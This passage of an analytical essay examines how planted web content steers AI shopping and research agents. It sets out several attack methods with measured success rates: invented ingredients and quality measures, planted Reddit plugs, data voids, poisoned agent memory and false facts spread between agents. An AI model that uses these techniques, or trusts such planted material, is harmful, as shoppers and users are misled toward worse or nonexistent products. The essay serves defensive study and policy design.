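Part of this behavior might even seem reasonable. An agent doesn't have to believe a warning to act on it, because a small chance of serious harm can outweigh a small difference in quality. The advantage that the attacker's product deserves is

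probability that the substance is real and harmful × probability that a rival contains it × size of the harm

Suppose two products are half a point apart on the ten-point scale, and the harm would lower a product's score by 10 points. If the agent sets each of the two probabilities at one in four, the advantage is 0.625 points, which is more than the gap, so the agent picks the worse product. A warning can therefore decide a close ranking even when the agent thinks it is probably false.

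This reasoning should have failed because the second probability, that a rival contained the invented substance, was close to zero. Every beauty listing included a full list of ingredients, and none contained the substance. Opus compared the claim with those lists in 60% of its explanations for beauty products. In one, it noted that all seven products were free of the substance, but still credited the attacker's with "a meaningful reassurance" because its listing included the claim.

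### Useful habits that an attacker can combine

Davidson and colleagues call this an *on-policy* attack because it exploits caution, openness to new concepts and decisiveness, which are habits that developers want. They argue that testing these habits one at a time will not reveal the weakness, because it appears only when an attacker combines them.

Removing any one of the habits would cause problems. An agent without caution would recommend products that really are dangerous, and one that never commits to a ranking is of little use to a shopper. An agent also cannot simply distrust unfamiliar terms, since the models in the study had trouble telling invented concepts from real new ones.

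The experiments support the claim that the combination is exploitable, but they don't show that each habit is necessary. The researchers varied the planted text, its position, the length of the list and the amount of reasoning, but not the habits themselves. They also say they can't tell whether the habits come from safety training or from the text that models learn from before it.

The attack also depends on the agent inferring that competitors who say nothing may well be hiding something, which developers have no reason to want. An agent could keep all three habits and still ask how likely the other products are to contain the substance. Only Opus and Gemini Pro adopted the argument from silence in their explanations, Opus in 30% to 78% of cases and Gemini Pro in 14% to 28%. They were also the models that the search result most clearly steered.

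The risk outside the laboratory could be larger or smaller than these results suggest. Davidson and colleagues did not tune their planted texts for effect, and capable models sometimes recognized them as part of a test, so a more believable fabrication could work better. But the table's results apply only if the agent has already searched for the term and found the attacker's page. A separate test measured how often agents looked up the invented term unprompted. Its rates are lower bounds because each agent had only one search call, and one that first looked up a brand name might have searched for the ingredient next. The researchers also caution that their samples were fairly small and came from four kinds of listing.

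### A rule against steering agents

Davidson and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to review the listing policies of 15 platforms for products, jobs and holiday rentals, and checked a sample of its answers themselves. All 15 require sellers to describe their own offers truthfully, and the attacker's sentence meets that requirement. Only three (Amazon, eBay and TikTok Shop) require fairness toward competitors. Eight forbid tricks that manipulate search rankings, such as hidden text, but the attacker's sentence is visible and the agent searches on other websites. None of the policies protects an agent that reads a listing on someone's behalf.

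The researchers propose a rule called *instruction integrity*, under which nobody may write a listing to steer the AI system that processes it. The rule would cover both direct orders to an agent and content meant to make the agent fetch and trust material the attacker has prepared. Checking every listing would take too much work, because a platform would have to figure out which searches a sentence might trigger and what they would return. The researchers hope that occasional spot checks would deter attackers, and they think it is useful to state clearly who is at fault even when nobody is caught.

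Deciding what counts as steering is difficult. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that content tuned to the way an agent weighs legitimate evidence is hard to classify. Read literally, their rule would ban the rewritten descriptions in Allouah and colleagues' shop. It would also ban most of what the sellers did in Tang and colleagues' tool market, where a seller that listed real features more clearly was also trying to get an agent to choose it. A narrower rule could allow only statements that would help a buyer who already knew all the facts. That rule would permit a clearer list of features but not the promise to leave out an imaginary ingredient, since that promise is true of every product on the site.

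## How do planted facts reach an agent?

Davidson and colleagues simulated the search for their invented ingredient, so it always returned the planted page. On the real web, an attacker also has to get the agent to find the page. A planted fact must pass four stages: someone publishes it and it stays up, the agent retrieves it, the agent uses it in its answer, and the agent or its user acts on that answer.

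Zhang and colleagues, the Cornell Tech researchers who invented the Austin restaurant, measured the two middle stages. They call a run *exposed* if the agent retrieves the planted text, and they count a *mention* if the final report names the attacker's product. An agent can't name an invented product that it never read about, so

mention rate = exposure rate × mention rate given exposure

In one of their tests, the agent was exposed in 60.6% of runs, and 50.6% of the exposed reports named the product. Multiplying the two gives a mention rate of 30.7%. (For a real product the formula would need another term, because the agent might name it anyway.)

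The other two stages reduce the figure further. Suppose moderators delete half of all planted posts before a search engine indexes them, and a third of users follow the agent's recommendation. The attack then changes the behavior of about 5% of users. Halving the share that gets through any one stage halves the result, so a defender can work on whichever stage is easiest to obstruct.

Getting planted text retrieved can be hard. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues found that ordinary queries to 11 standard test collections never retrieved planted text unless the attacker had tuned it for retrieval. The planted texts carried commands that had little to do with the query. A false claim about a product resembles a question about that product, so planted facts are probably easier to get retrieved than planted commands.

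### Pages that agents keep finding

An attacker can also add text to a page that agents already retrieve. Anyone can comment on a Reddit thread or edit a Wikipedia article. To find out how much agents rely on such pages, Zhang and colleagues put together 176 questions in 11 clusters. Each cluster contained many wordings of one or a few questions, such as how to cancel Comcast's internet service or which dating app suits divorced men over 50. They chose topics where community advice is useful and manipulation could be profitable, so the questions don't represent web searches in general.

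Three open-source deep-research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, answered every question using Google results. Between 17% and 23% of the pages they retrieved came from eight platforms where users write the content, and Reddit supplied more than half of those pages.

An attacker needs a page that comes up however the user words the question. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a page's *recurrence*:

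recurrence = questions for which the agent retrieves the page ÷ questions in the cluster

Even an agent that runs dozens of searches keeps returning to the same few editable pages for many topics. For each system, at least 10 of the 11 question clusters had a user-written page that came up for two or more questions. OmniThink, for example, retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners. Questions about cancellation had the most of these recurring pages, and questions about weight-loss supplements had almost none.

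### What the agents did with planted text

As in the restaurant example, the researchers changed only what the agent received. For each system, they chose the user-written pages it had retrieved most often in earlier runs with no added text. Their software added a plug for an invented product to the end of a page's text only when the agent retrieved one of these pages.

In the main test, the agents saw only search snippets of about 25 words. These systems normally get nothing more from Reddit, because Reddit blocks simple downloads. The software added about 13 words. In another test, the agents received whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with about 130 words added.

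| Test | System | Exposed | Named the product, given exposure | Named the product, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets, one page altered | Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| | STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| | OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |
| Snippets, three pages altered | Co-STORM | 66% | 62% | 41% |
| | STORM | 88% | 52% | 46% |
| | OmniThink | 79% | 42% | 33% |
| Full threads, three pages altered | Co-STORM | 36% | 53% | 19% |
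| | STORM | 76% | 41% | 31% |
| | OmniThink | 62% | 30% | 18% |

The paper's abstract says that 38–51% of reports cited the planted text. Those figures are actually the share of reports that named the product when one page was altered and the agent saw the planted text. Across all runs, including those in which the agent never saw the text, 22–37% of reports named the product.

Placing the planted plug in a long thread protected the agents only a little. The plug made up at most 4% of the text they retrieved, yet when they were exposed to it, their mention rate was only 9 to 12 percentage points lower than in the three-page snippet test.

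How easily a planted page steered a report depended on the system's design and on the product. Co-STORM puts every snippet it retrieves into its knowledge base, and it cited the planted page in every exposed run. OmniThink keeps only the passages that best match each part of its report, and it was the hardest to steer. In the one-page snippet test, STORM named a fake roadside assistance company in every exposed report and a fake cryptocurrency in none, though each cluster had few exposed runs. The researchers suspect that models are more skeptical of unknown coins.

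All three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Exposure depends largely on the search engine and on how the system searches, so the exposure rates probably still hold roughly for similar systems. Mention rates after exposure are less certain to hold, because Chen and colleagues found wide differences between newer models. Zhang and colleagues didn't test how long a planted comment would survive moderation, but they always put the text at the end of the page, the worst place for an attacker.

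### Fake supplements and commercial systems

After the press covered an early version of the paper, moderators of a supplements forum on Reddit said people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through the forum. Zhang and colleagues then adapted 460 questions from similar forums, mostly about substances with little reliable evidence, and planted praise for a compound that doesn't exist. Co-STORM was exposed to the planted text in 99 of the 460 runs (21.5%), and the compound appeared in 46 reports (10% of runs). These questions were more varied than the earlier clusters, so a planted text reached fewer of them.

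The paper says these reports recommended the compound, but the researchers counted mentions of it. The example report they print says only that some users had switched to the compound for better energy and recovery. That could still prompt a reader to look for it.

The researchers couldn't run the attack on OpenAI Deep Research or Gemini Deep Research. They had no way to intercept searches on the companies' servers, and posting false text on the live web would have misled real people. Instead, they counted citations to user-written pages, which made up 12.1% of Gemini's citations (623 of 5,157) but only 0.4% of OpenAI's (3 of 748). OpenAI's system may retrieve few of these pages, or it may read them without citing them.

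In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 34 studies of search and research agents and found none that had planted content for a commercial deep-research product and followed it through to the final report. Twenty-three of the studies assumed an attacker who publishes new pages. Only three considered an attacker who edits existing pages, even though such an attacker can benefit from the search ranking and reputation those pages already have.

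### What do filters cost?

Zhang and colleagues tried defenses at three points. The simplest was to block all eight user-written platforms. This stops attacks through those sites, but Co-STORM didn't search more widely to compensate, so it used an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. A grading model's average score for the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers still say blocking degrades the reports, because they doubt the score reflects the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible for questions about restaurants or dating apps, but they haven't shown it. Blocking also misses smaller forums, hacked sites and any other platform not on the list.

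The researchers also considered having a language model screen each snippet. They estimate that screening only the user-written pages would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and screening everything would add 33–61%. They give no figure for how much planted text the screening would catch.

Filters that need less computation look for garbled text, which some older attacks produce. Here the planted text was more fluent than genuine Reddit comments, so a filter that discarded the least fluent text would remove real users' opinions and keep the adverts.

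Checking the finished report didn't help either. An attacked report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on different questions in the cluster were to each other. This is a weak test, since two reports on the same question should be similar anyway. But an attack that adds only a sentence or two gives a similarity check little to detect, and a real defender would rarely have a clean report for comparison.

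### Topics that nobody else writes about

A planted page usually has to compete with everything else published on its topic, but it has almost no competition in a *data void*, a topic on which little else is published. The invented ingredient created a data void, but some topics, such as an obscure supplement, are already data voids. Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, describes a stunt in which a writer got ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools to tell users that the writer was very good at eating hot dogs. Hardly any other page would have discussed the writer's hot dog eating.

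Luo and colleagues measured how much competition matters. They built an offline collection of pages about 20 types of product, with five invented models of each. One model was clearly the best, and the attacker wanted the agent to pick the third-best. In one version of the collection each type had 18 honest pages, and in the other it had 6. The attacker added three pages in both versions, which made up 14% or 33% of the pages on that product type. The table shows how often the agent chose the attacker's product, in 100 runs for each figure:

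| What the attacker's pages did | 18 honest pages | 6 honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the product | 0% | 6% |
| Praised it and told AI systems to pick it | 5% | 1% |
| Introduced an invented quality measure on which it led | 16% | 28% |

With no planted pages, the agent always chose the best model. Plain praise mostly failed because the honest pages contradicted it, but they could not refute a measure the attacker had made up. The agent went on to search for the invented measure by name in 72% of runs with 18 honest pages and 88% of runs with 6, and only the attacker's pages discussed that measure.

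The agent should have been suspicious because none of the honest pages mentioned the measure. Suppose each honest page had an independent 30% chance of mentioning a measure that really mattered. The chance that 6 honest pages would all omit it is then about 12%, and the chance that 18 would is about 0.2%. An agent that has read 18 honest pages without seeing the measure therefore has strong grounds to doubt it, much stronger than after reading 6.

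An agent can mention a planted fact without acting on it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash included the invented measure in every report but chose the attacker's product in only 2.5% of runs with 18 honest pages and 7.5% of runs with 6. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash chose it in 22.5% and 47.5% of runs, respectively. The Cornell Tech study counts only mentions, so its results can't be used to distinguish agents that merely repeat a planted fact from those that act on it.

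In Luo and colleagues' tests of defenses on those two models, a filter designed to detect commands flagged none of the pages about the invented measure. Telling the agent to cross-check its sources cut the attack's success from 20% to 8.8%, but it also cut correct choices from 100% to 86% when nobody had planted anything. The more cautious agent often declined to pick a winner. The researchers' own defense labels pages that the agent found only by searching for a term that came from a single site. It didn't reduce correct choices, but it cut the attack's success only to 15%.

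Contrary evidence also helps agents that revise their plans as they work to resist planted material. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning*, found that planted material succeeded 58.8% of the time when an agent's tools returned no contrary evidence and 43.5% under normal retrieval. The first round of feedback corrected 46% of the plans that the material had skewed. The next two rounds corrected only 13% and 7% of those still skewed, so an agent that doesn't retrieve contrary evidence early may never correct its plan.

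### False facts in an agent's memory

The research systems above start each question with no memory of earlier ones, but many assistants now save notes and reuse them. If an assistant saves a false fact, it can affect later tasks even after the original page is gone. Suppose an assistant has a 5% chance of reading a planted page in any one task. Without memory, the page can affect 5% of the assistant's tasks. If the assistant saves what it reads, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of holding the false fact after 20 tasks.

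TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a hypothetical scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a page about travel disruption, where hidden text names a company as the official provider for emergency bookings. The assistant saves this as a fact and recommends the company a month later, when the user's flight is canceled. TechRadar also cites MINJA, an attack that planted false records in agents' memories in over 95% of attempts and achieved its goal in over 70%. The researchers tested it on small or older models, and a later paper noted that the test conditions were idealized.

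Forcepoint suggests storing the source of every memory, treating unfamiliar companies and contacts as riskier, and asking the user when a new memory contradicts an old one. The check for contradictions can't catch a false fact in a data void, because the agent has no older memory for it to contradict.

False facts can also spread between agents. 机器之心's *AI也会「以讹传讹」？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a study that put one lying agent among five ordinary ones, which could talk to each other, save memories, search, and publish articles on a simulated web. When asked directly about a set of false statements, the ten models tested accepted at most 9.1% of them. After ten rounds of interaction, the ordinary agents accepted between 34% and 96%, depending on the model and on which agents could talk to each other. GPT-5.5's acceptance rate rose from 2.6% to an average of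 50.4%.

In a test with two small models, the liar stopped after five rounds. Five rounds later, average acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point. The liar's articles stayed online, and agents that accepted a claim had published articles supporting it, so the test can't separate the effect of memory from that of search. But it suggests that removing the attacker isn't enough if the agents keep their notes and the articles stay online.

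### What has happened outside the laboratory?

In March 2026, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, demonstrated an attack on real AI products in its annual consumer-rights show. According to 机器之心, industry insiders made up a smart wristband called the Apollo-9 and used a marketing tool to write and publish articles about it. Two hours later, an AI product could describe the wristband, citing articles from the same day. The insiders then added fake expert reviews, industry rankings and customer reviews, and two AI products listed it near the top of their recommendations for health wristbands. The attack had no known victim. Zang and colleagues note that the same show reported on companies that use fabricated articles to get their own products recommended.

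Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai plant false stories to show how readily AI systems repeat them. The group began in January 2026 and has about 45,000 members, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. One of its stories said that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies, and a fake news site called WKNA49 ran a version of it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI feature, Search Assist, stated the deaths as fact in June. Search Assist cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and it fixed the answer. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts are clearly satire (*Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, 2026).

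A heavily covered subject can still contain a data void around one odd claim. Few people get more coverage than Trump, but hardly anyone writes that he has not died of rabies. Search Assist gave users a false answer, but the incident record doesn't list anyone who acted on it.

Companies are trying similar methods. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that moderators of the r/biohackers forum banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy because sellers were planting content for AI systems to find. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a thread in which someone asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app, then added a link to the app once the thread had attracted comments. A moderator suspected that the app's makers had written the post and eventually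 deleted the thread. In TechSpot's *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, a moderator worries about how to prevent physical harm. These accounts are good evidence of attempts, but they don't establish that an AI system sent anyone to a harmful product.

The most specific account of a financial loss comes from a weak source, the self-published post *AI被投毒案例是怎么回事？* (老李看消费, 2026). The post reports that a man in Zhengzhou asked an AI about repairing his washing machine, got a fake customer service number, and lost 240 yuan to a sham repair. The lack of better-documented cases is only weak evidence that such losses are rare, because someone who buys a worse product on an agent's advice will seldom find out that a planted page was the reason.

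## When is an agent manipulable?

The attacks so far range from an honestly reported test to a wristband that doesn't exist, but they depend on much the same conditions:

1. Some belief that the agent could reach would change its action.
2. The attacker prefers the new action to the one the agent would otherwise take.
3. The attacker's message gets into the agent's context.
4. The agent believes the message enough to act on it, because something binds the sender, because honest senders say the same thing, or because the agent makes a mistake.
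5. No independent evidence settles the matter.
6. The attacker expects to gain more than the attack costs.

Steering is impossible without the first three. For example, if an agent may buy only from shops on its user's list, nothing it reads can steer it to another shop, because no belief would make it buy there. Steering also fails if the agent gives the required belief a prior of exactly zero, because no likelihood ratio can raise odds of zero.

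An attacker needs the agent to believe its message only when it wants the agent to abandon its default. Suppose a rival wants to stop the agent from buying a device. The agent declines by default, but it would buy after a favorable review from the honest reviewer, which happens 38% of the time. If the rival's pages displace that review from the search results, the agent always declines, even if it doesn't believe them. The seller has a harder task, because the agent will buy only if it assigns the seller's message a likelihood ratio of at least 7/3.

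Independent evidence raises the ratio that the seller's message needs. One unfavorable review from the honest reviewer lowers the agent's belief from 0.3 to 0.10, which raises the required ratio from 2.3 to 9.3. After two such reviews from different reviewers, the required ratio is 37. But evidence protects an agent only if the agent uses it, and Claude Opus 4.8 once accepted the invented-ingredient claim even after checking the ingredient lists.

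The condition on cost is about whether anyone will try an attack, not whether it would work. If 10,000 people ask an agent about a kind of product, 5% of them switch to the attacker's brand, and each sale brings a profit of £3, the attacker earns £1,500 from a forum comment that costs almost nothing. Companies already spend heavily to be found by ordinary search engines, and Zhang and colleagues put that industry at more than $80 billion a year. Some attackers, such as pranksters, don't need a profit.

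### Why a correct agent can't expect to lose

No test could harm a correct agent in the device example, and the same holds for any information and any decision. An agent with a correct model of how its information came about can't expect to do worse than by ignoring it. The proof is short. Take any message m. The agent compares its default action with the alternatives, using the correct probabilities given m, and switches only if an alternative is at least as good. So for every m,

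expected utility of the agent's choice given m ≥ expected utility of the default given m

Multiplying both sides by the probability of m and summing over all messages gives the agent's average result when it reads the messages on the left, and its average result when it always takes the default on the right. An agent that ignores the messages always takes the default, so reading them is at least as good on average.

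Philosophers call this Good's theorem, after a 1967 paper by I. J. Good. Economists usually cite stronger results that David Blackwell published in the early 1950s, which compare one source of information with another. If adding noise to one source would reproduce a second, a correct agent does at least as well with the first in every decision. For example, relabeling three in seven of a perfect test's failures as passes gives the seller's best test. No correct agent would prefer the seller's test to the perfect one, whatever a bad purchase costs.

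The proof requires the agent to know how often each message appears in each state, taking into account who writes the pages, what they leave out and how the search engine picks pages. It holds whatever the sender's motives are.

### Misjudging how many pages lie

The likeliest error on the web is a wrong estimate of how many pages lie. Suppose again that a share a of pages comes from liars and the rest are honest. An agent that buys whenever its page says "sound" is right about every sound device, and about a defective one only if an honest writer wrote the page:

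P(right) = 0.3 + 0.7(1 − a) = 1 − 0.7a

Never buying is right 70% of the time, so buying on "sound" is better only while the share a is below 3/7, about 43%. The agent doesn't know a, so it buys if it believes a is at most 3/7.

| True share of liars | Right if the agent buys on "sound" | Right if it never buys |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 70% |
| 30% | 79% | 70% |
| 43% (3/7) | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 58% | 70% |
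| 100% | 30% | 70% |

The agent is harmed only if the true share is above 3/7 and it believes the share is below that. Other errors are less serious. An agent that puts the share at 5% when it is really 40% is still right 72% of the time. One that wrongly thinks most pages are deceptive can lose up to 30 points of accuracy compared with reading honest pages, but its accuracy never falls below 70%.

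If the agent is unsure of the share of liars, it should use its average estimate. Suppose five in eight topics have 10% liars, three in eight have 90%, and the agent can't tell which kind it is reading about. The average is 40%, so it buys on "sound". It is right 93% of the time on the first kind of topic and 37% on the second, or 72% overall. This meets the theorem's standard, but users who ask about the second kind of topic would be much better off with an agent that ignored every page.

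The problem is worse because attackers choose their topics. They have most to gain where agents trust what they read and few honest pages compete, so an agent can infer little about the share of lies on those topics from the share across the whole web. An agent that could identify the targeted topics would decline on those, buy on "sound" elsewhere, and be right 84% of the time.

A wrong estimate can also lead an agent to choose the wrong source. An agent that thinks 20% of a site's pages lie expects to be right 86% of the time if it relies on the site, so it prefers the site to the honest reviewer, with whom it would be right 80% of the time. If 60% of the pages really lie, relying on the site makes it right only 58% of the time. Roel and Staab (2021) work out when wrong beliefs and misread information reverse the ranking of two sources in this way. In their model, where a decision-maker's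 own actions also produce information, each of the two mistakes lowers welfare even for people who allow that they may be mistaken.

### Believing too much and believing too little

Whether an updating error can cause harm depends on its direction. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) shows that for any agent that overreacts to information, moving further from its prior than Bayes' rule allows, there is some decision in which information makes it worse off than no information. The possible loss has no upper limit. An agent that underreacts, by stopping partway between its prior and the correct posterior, never does worse than with no information.

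The seller's slightly laxer test, which half of the defective devices pass, shows the danger of overreaction. A pass should raise the agent's belief from 0.3 to 0.46. If the agent overreacts and ends at 0.52, it buys every device that passes and is right 65% of the time instead of 70%. An agent that moves only halfway to the correct posterior makes a different mistake. A favorable review from the honest reviewer should raise its belief to 0.63, but it stops at 0.47 and declines. It remains right 70% of the time, missing the ten percentage points that the review would have added.

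*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) proves the same guarantee for receivers whose belief is always a fixed mixture of the prior and the correct posterior. Such a receiver can even do better than a correct one. To sell to the halfway agent, the seller needs a test that raises the correct probability to 0.7, which brings the agent's own belief to 0.5. That test passes only 18% of the defective devices, and the agent is right 87% of the time. The paper also shows that, with more than two actions, a sender who knows about the bias can leave the receiver better or worse off than a sender who doesn't.

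A seller that doesn't know the agent's bias can learn it by starting with a test that is too strict and relaxing it in small steps, watching whether the agent still buys. It is better to approach the limit from the strict side because a test that is slightly too strict loses a few sales, while one that is slightly too lax loses all of them. Pan and colleagues designed a method that learns so quickly that the seller's total loss grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

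An agent that underreacts to all evidence can do worse when it gets more detail. In an example of Whitmeyer's, an agent that moves halfway earns an average of 5 from a test with two possible results and about 4.6 from a more informative test with three. It wrongly ignores the middle result, which the simpler test merges with the highest one. Whitmeyer proves that among rules that distort every source's evidence in the same way, only Bayes' rule ensures that more information never hurts and sometimes helps.

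But an agent doesn't necessarily protect itself by halving its trust in everything, because underreaction is measured from the *correct* posterior. If every page calls its device sound, the correct posterior after reading one is still 0.3, and any rise is an overreaction. A credulous agent would go to 1. An agent that moves only halfway there ends up at 0.65, so it buys every device and is right 30% of the time.

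The same applies to a wrong prior. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) models a receiver who misunderstands how two parts of a problem are connected. His misunderstanding hurts him and helps the sender when it makes him overestimate how often they want the same action. Underestimating this helps him and hurts the sender. In the device example, the seller and the user both want a sale when the device is sound, so the dangerous mistake for the user is to overestimate the prior probability that it is sound.

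### How a correct agent can still lose

The theorem also makes assumptions about the world outside the agent. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's unqualified conclusion clearly false and examines what the proof assumes. Three of these assumptions are doubtful on the web.

The proof compares reading a page with ignoring it, and assumes that the page displaced nothing. Suppose the agent reads one page, and a planted page has pushed the honest reviewer's page off the list. An agent that isn't fooled by the planted page still drops from 80% to 70%. By the proof's comparison, the page hasn't harmed the agent, since ignoring it would also leave the agent at 70%, but the attack has left the user ten percentage points worse off.

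Reading must also take no time or computing power. Reading one page adds 0.3 − 0.7a to the agent's chance of being right, where a is the share of pages that are deceptive. If the time and computing power needed to read it are equivalent to losing 0.02 from that chance, the page is worth reading only when a is below 40%, instead of 43%. An agent often has to read a page to discover that it is worthless. Reading ten worthless pages would be equivalent to losing 0.2, twice what the honest review is worth.

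The last assumption is that the agent's reading doesn't change anyone's behavior. Suppose a sale is worth £100 to a seller, who can get an unforgeable certificate of soundness for £20. An agent with no other information declines any device without a certificate. Sellers of sound devices therefore pay for one, and the agent is right every time.

Now suppose the agent and the sellers see the honest reviewer's verdict first. After an unfavorable review, nothing changes. After a favorable one, the agent's belief is 0.63, which is high enough to buy without a certificate, so sellers may stop paying for certificates. If they do, the agent buys every favorably reviewed device, including the defective ones, and is right 86% of the time overall. Reading honest reviews and interpreting them correctly has lowered its accuracy by 14 percentage points. The agent could avoid this loss by insisting on a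 certificate regardless of the reviews, because it is also a stable outcome for sellers to keep certifying.

In other games, the receiver has no such escape. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) proves that information gathered beforehand can hurt a receiver when there are three or more states and actions. In one of its examples, the sender conveys nothing useful in any equilibrium once the receiver is too sure that certain types of sender are absent.

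### Do rival senders restore the truth?

An agent that can't lose by listening to one self-interested sender may still gain nothing, as with the seller's best test. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a larger version of the problem. An AI adviser sees a string of ones and zeros. The user wants to guess each digit correctly, and the adviser wants her to guess 1 as often as possible. When the adviser uses the scheme that is best for it, the user's score is at most one and a half times what it would be without advice. If the digits are independent of each other, she gains nothing. The largest gain among the paper's examples is about 26%, in a case with six digits.

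This can change completely if a rival sender wants the agent to decline and can also commit to tests. If the agent's belief that a device is sound is at least 0.5 but short of certainty, the rival gains from a further test that confirms a few sound devices and lowers the agent's belief about the rest to just under 0.5. If the belief is above zero but below 0.5, the seller gains from a test that raises it to 0.5 for some devices and lowers it to zero for the others. One of the two senders therefore gains from another test whenever the agent is in doubt, so in the only stable outcome the agent learns exactly which devices are sound.

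*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) shows more generally that greater competition tends to reveal more information if each sender can choose any test, including one whose results depend on the other senders' results. People behaved roughly as this theory predicts in a laboratory experiment reported in *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021), where two competing senders who took turns revealed more in total than a single sender did.

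*Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models sellers who compete for one buyer by choosing how much to reveal about their own offers. Each seller reveals more as the number of sellers grows, and would reveal everything if there were infinitely many.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask when competing AI advisers with different biases serve a user as well as one unbiased adviser would. Their main condition is that some weighted sum of the advisers' utilities comes close to the user's. For example, a doctor might consult several medical models whose utilities each reward good treatment for the patient but also favor the sponsor's drug. Averaging these utilities cancels out the preferences for particular drugs and leaves the shared reward for good treatment. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*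 (2026) extends the model to many users and finds that competition still forces full disclosure when advisers can talk to each user privately.

The device sellers don't meet this condition. Each wants its own device bought whether or not it is sound, so no weighted sum of their utilities depends on quality. Their preferences for particular brands may cancel out, but they all want the user to buy something. Competition can correct a bias only if some sender doesn't share it, so if every device in a category is defective, no seller has a reason to say so.

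These models also assume commitment, which ordinary web pages lack. If the seller always posts "sound" and its rival always posts "defective", the agent sees the same two claims for every device and learns nothing. The agent is better off if both sides can prove what they say. A rival that can prove a defect will do so, which protects even an agent that wouldn't have questioned the seller's silence. But the rival must know about the defect, have proof of it and get that proof to the agent. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition may be unnecessary for a sophisticated decision-maker who knows the relevant variables and the senders' interests, and that it isn't generally sufficient for one who is unsophisticated or badly informed.

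An attacker can also avoid competition by inventing an ingredient, or fake it by writing several pages that look independent.

### Four attacks compared

In all four attacks below, the sender wants the agent to make a choice it would not otherwise make, and some belief would lead the agent to make it. The attacks differ in how they meet the remaining conditions.

| Attack | How it gets in | Why the agent believes it | What could settle the matter | Cost to the attacker | When it harms |
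|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's best test (Kamenica and Gentzkow) | The seller must publish the result | Commitment | A stricter test | A real test | Never, if the agent knows the test and has the right prior |
| Refund offer (Schlichtkrull) | The agent finds it while comparing fares | Honest sellers could make the same offer | Records of past refunds | One web page | When more such offers are false than the agent assumes, and too many to justify buying |
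| Plug on a forum page (Zhang and colleagues) | The page comes up for many wordings of a question | Genuine comments surround it | Evidence that the product exists | One comment | When the user follows the advice and a real alternative was better |
| Invented ingredient (Davidson and colleagues) | The agent searches for the unfamiliar term | Error: it treats competitors' silence as a bad sign | The competitors' ingredient lists | One sentence in a listing and a few planted pages | When the product displaces a better one |

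## Do skeptical priors protect an agent?

Most attacks that harm an agent work because it believes too much, so the obvious defense is to make it more skeptical. A developer could do this in three different ways. A *lower prior* makes the agent expect fewer devices to be sound. A *higher bar* makes it buy only when it is, say, 80% sure instead of 50%. *Shrinkage* moves every large claim toward what is typical for its kind.

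### A lower prior

The likelihood ratio that an agent needs before it buys depends on both its bar and its prior:

required ratio = odds at the bar ÷ prior odds

A bar of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1, so an agent with a prior of 0.3 needs a likelihood ratio of 2.33 to reach it, and one with a prior of 0.1 needs a ratio of 9.

An attacker who can post several messages can easily overcome a low prior. Suppose the agent gives every favorable review a likelihood ratio of 4 and treats reviews as independent. The attacker needs one fake review if the prior is 0.3, two if it is 0.1, four if it is 0.01, and only ten if it is one in a million. Each review multiplies the odds by four, so even an extreme prior adds little to the attacker's work. A low prior protects the agent only if the agent judges the strength of the evidence roughly correctly, and forged evidence works by making the agent misjudge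 that strength.

A prior that is too low also reduces accuracy when nobody is lying. If 30% of devices are sound but the agent believes 10% are, an honest favorable review raises its belief only to 31%, so the agent declines and loses the ten percentage points of accuracy that the review would have added.

### A higher bar against a real test

Suppose instead that the agent keeps the correct prior of 0.3 but commits to buying only at a posterior of 0.8 or more. The prior odds are 3/7 and the odds at 0.8 are 4, so the required likelihood ratio is 9.33. If the seller must run a real test and publish the result, the seller's best test is again one where a pass raises the agent's posterior exactly to the threshold, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example. Out of 1,000 devices, all 300 sound ones pass, and so do 75 of the 700 defective ones. The agent buys these 375 devices, and its only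 mistakes are the 75 defective ones.

For any bar t of at least 0.5, the agent buys 0.3 ÷ t of the devices and is right with probability 1.3 − 0.3 ÷ t:

| Bar | Defective devices that pass the seller's best test | Agent buys | Agent is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 37.5% | 92.5% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 33% | 97% |
| 1 | 0% | 30% | 100% |

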